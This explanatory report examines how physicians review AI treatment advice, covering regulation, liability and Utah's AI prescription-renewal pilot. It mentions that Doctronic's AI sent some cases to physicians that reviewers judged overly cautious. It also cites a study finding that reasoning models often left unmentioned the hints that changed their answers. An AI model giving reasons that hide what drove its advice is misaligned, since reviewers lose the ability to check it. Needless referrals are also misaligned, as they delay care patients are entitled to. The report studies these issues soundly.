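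Physicians in Boston compared AI and human plans for the same real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, studied Google's AMIE, the system g-AMIE derives from. Patients with an urgent primary care appointment first described their problem to AMIE in a text chat while a physician watched for safety problems. Their clinician then received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers withheld from everyone involved in the patient's care.

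For each of the 98 patients in the analysis, three physicians rated AMIE's plan and the clinician's plan, after software had put both into the same format. They correctly guessed which was which in 59% of cases, not significantly better than chance. Their ratings of the two plans did not differ significantly for appropriateness (p = 0.1) or safety (p = 1.0), but they rated the clinicians' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

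The clinicians had an advantage because they had seen the patient and could use the full record, while AMIE had only the chat. The raters were internists who helped run the study, most of them at the same hospital, so they may have shared the clinicians' idea of what was practical. A few of the clinicians were nurse practitioners rather than physicians. Even so, the result fits the finding that language models order more tests than physicians do, and it shows that rating appropriateness alone can miss what a clinic needs to know. The plans may also have been similar partly because the clinicians had read AMIE's possible diagnoses.

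### When the choice affects a real patient

A study of radiation treatment for cancer found that physicians' choices can change when a patient will receive the plan they choose. In 2021, a team at the University Health Network (UHN) in Toronto tested software that planned radiation doses for prostate cancer. Physicians compared its plans with human ones without knowing which was which, first for 50 past patients and then for 50 patients awaiting treatment. Overall, they considered 89% of the software's plans acceptable and preferred them in 72% of comparisons. But they chose the software's plan less often when it would be used for treatment, in 61% of comparisons, down from 83% for past patients (p = 0.02), according to Hospital Healthcare.

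The hospital's own account, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, treats the drop as a warning against deploying AI systems without adequate validation. Physicians couldn't tell the plans apart, so they could not have acted on the distrust of AI that the title suggests was to blame. They may have examined the plans more carefully, or given more weight to a particular patient's risks, once the consequences were real. The two sets of patients may also have differed, and the researchers could not fully explain the change. Physicians still chose the software's plan for most of the patients they treated, but less often than in the simulation.

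## What do law and liability ask of the physician who reviews?

A physician's decision to accept or reject an AI plan for a real patient has legal consequences. In the United States, software that advises on treatment can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a professional can check its advice. If the advice harms a patient, the patient may sue the professional who followed it. Both rules assume that physicians can review AI advice properly. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that.

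### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
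2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when treating a patient.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show the patient information relevant to its recommendation and point out any missing data. The FDA's advice is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

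Two of the agency's examples show which software it treats as a device. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can qualify as non-device software if it provides the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and identifies those that best match the patient. A program that ranks depression treatments without doing either is a device.

The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The AI Clinician would therefore probably count as a device. The model that wrote the plan for the librarian with suspected hypothyroidism is more likely to be exempt, since it worked from a written description and nobody had to act within minutes.

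### Can a physician check a language model's reasons?

The fourth condition concerns the purpose of the software, so a product could meet it even if most of its users accepted its advice without reading it.

Another problem is that the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its advice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old and the questions were not about patients, but the supposedly independent analyses in Everett and colleagues' trial had a similar problem.

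A physician can check the reasons a model gives without knowing what caused its advice, provided the sources it cites exist. If a model recommends a statin and cites a guideline, the physician can look up the guideline and calculate the patient's risk. But this won't reveal a fact the model overlooked or an influence it didn't mention. The FDA treats one mammography program as a device partly because professionals can't see which variables most influenced its recommendations. A language model can list such variables on request, but the list may be wrong. In its recommendations for the fourth condition, the FDA doesn't ask developers to test whether such lists are accurate.

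Checking takes time in ordinary practice as well as in emergencies. The adjudicators in the Cedars-Sinai study spent nearly twice as long on each case as a typical visit to Penda's clinics lasts. They were comparing two sets of decisions, so reviewing a single plan should be quicker, but a physician who opened every cited study could easily take longer.

### The European duty of oversight

European law makes human oversight a duty rather than a way to avoid regulation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and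 authority. Neither article sets a minimum review time or specifies how many errors an overseer should catch.

This duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, must comply from 2 December 2027.

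The duty could change before it applies. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main framework for these products.

### What mock jurors blame physicians for

American courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. The main experiments concern diagnosis, not treatment. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiology software company AZmed reports how many held the radiologist liable:

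| What the AI found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% sided with the patient when the story about the brain bleed did not mention AI. Disagreeing with the AI therefore harmed the radiologist's case much more than agreeing with it helped. With roughly 130 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance.

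Some participants also learned that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms. In the brain bleed case, this lowered the share who blamed a radiologist for disagreeing with the AI from 72.9% to 48.8%. Their reaction is understandable but hard to defend, since a patient with a 50% chance of a brain bleed needs a careful second look.

A later experiment tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected jurors' decisions. The AI had again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. According to Penn State, jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. A preprint of the study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, lists 282 participants. Recording an independent opinion before seeing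 the AI's result may therefore protect the physician in court, as well as protecting the patient.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a physician who accepted the advice than towards one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, a physician who rejected the advice received no similar leniency. The safest legal course was thus to follow an AI that recommended standard care, whatever the physician privately thought.

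Reading a short story alone is very different from hearing weeks of evidence and deliberating with other jurors, so the percentages poorly predict real verdicts. Physicians may still act on these percentages if they believe juries think this way.

### When agreement is a legal precaution

A physician who rejects AI advice leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. Accepting the advice is legally safer, particularly when it only adds a test. Suppose physicians disagree with 20 of every 100 recommendations but reject only eight, because rejecting the other 12 would look bad in court. The software would log 92% agreement, although the physicians agreed with only 80%. A developer could then cite the 92% as physicians' validation of the model.

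The mock-jury studies can't show how often this happens, because they tested jurors rather than physicians. But Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Bernstein worries about more defensive medicine. Language models already recommend more tests than physicians order, and the physician would have to justify leaving out each unnecessary one.

Researchers could estimate the distortion by asking physicians for a confidential opinion of each recommendation, stored outside the medical record, and comparing it with what the physicians accepted. They could also use plans that physicians wrote before seeing the advice, although a physician may change a plan for good medical reasons.

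### Who should be liable?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the Association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' performance and limitations. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the Association wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

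The American Medical Association argues that physicians can't always check the information behind an AI recommendation. The software might suggest a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Contracts can also leave physicians exposed to liability. In an Alabama case about a patient's death, the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The Association's framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's losses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

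The proposal fits awkwardly with the FDA exemption. Exempt software is supposed to let physicians review its advice independently, so a physician who accepts the advice without checking it is arguably not using the product as intended and might get no protection. If the physician can't verify the inputs, the software arguably shouldn't be exempt. Protecting physicians who accept unchecked advice would also weaken their reason to look for mistakes, and the physician is often the only person involved who has examined the patient.

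Other groups are arguing mainly about regulation, not malpractice. In August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In it, the agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). That monitoring could include independent clinicians reviewing samples of the product's real output.

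Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because flaws in opaque software are hard for users to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Neither position directly conflicts with the Association's liability shield, but monitoring after release would help show whether a harmful error came from the product or from how a physician used it.

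### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether physicians can eventually stop reviewing each decision. Since January 2026, a state agreement has allowed Doctronic, the company behind the 500-visit comparison, to use AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system covers 191 common drugs, but it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

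In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, a physician checks each of the first 250 patients' renewals before it goes to the pharmacy, and physicians review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Other accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the second phase checks only 10% of cases. The final phase relies on random samples.

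The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious.

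The 91% is the more useful figure because second reviewers looked only at renewals that the first had not approved, which could only raise the rate, as in the Watson study. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a problem recorded only in the patient's chart elsewhere. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record.

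Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation during the first phase. The state will not be able to give that answer after the first phase ends.

### What 250 clean renewals would prove

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If each renewal has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a simple upper bound:

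highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. That is up to 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. A system that made a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of passing this review. If physicians reviewed another 1,000 renewals and still found no errors, the bound would fall to 0.24%. They would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding an error to show that the rate was below one in 10,000.

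The bound is higher if the 250 counts patients rather than approved renewals. At the pilot's 72% approval rate, 250 patients with one request each would produce 180 renewals and a bound of about 1.7%. If the 250 is a total rather than a count for each drug class, 250 renewals across 191 drugs would average little more than one per drug, which is almost no evidence about the riskiest ones.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, a clean run of 250 gives a bound of 2.4%. Another assumption is that the system stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after reviewers called some referrals overly cautious. The extra approvals would be cases that the earlier version sent to a physician, so a clean record from before the change would provide little evidence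 about them.
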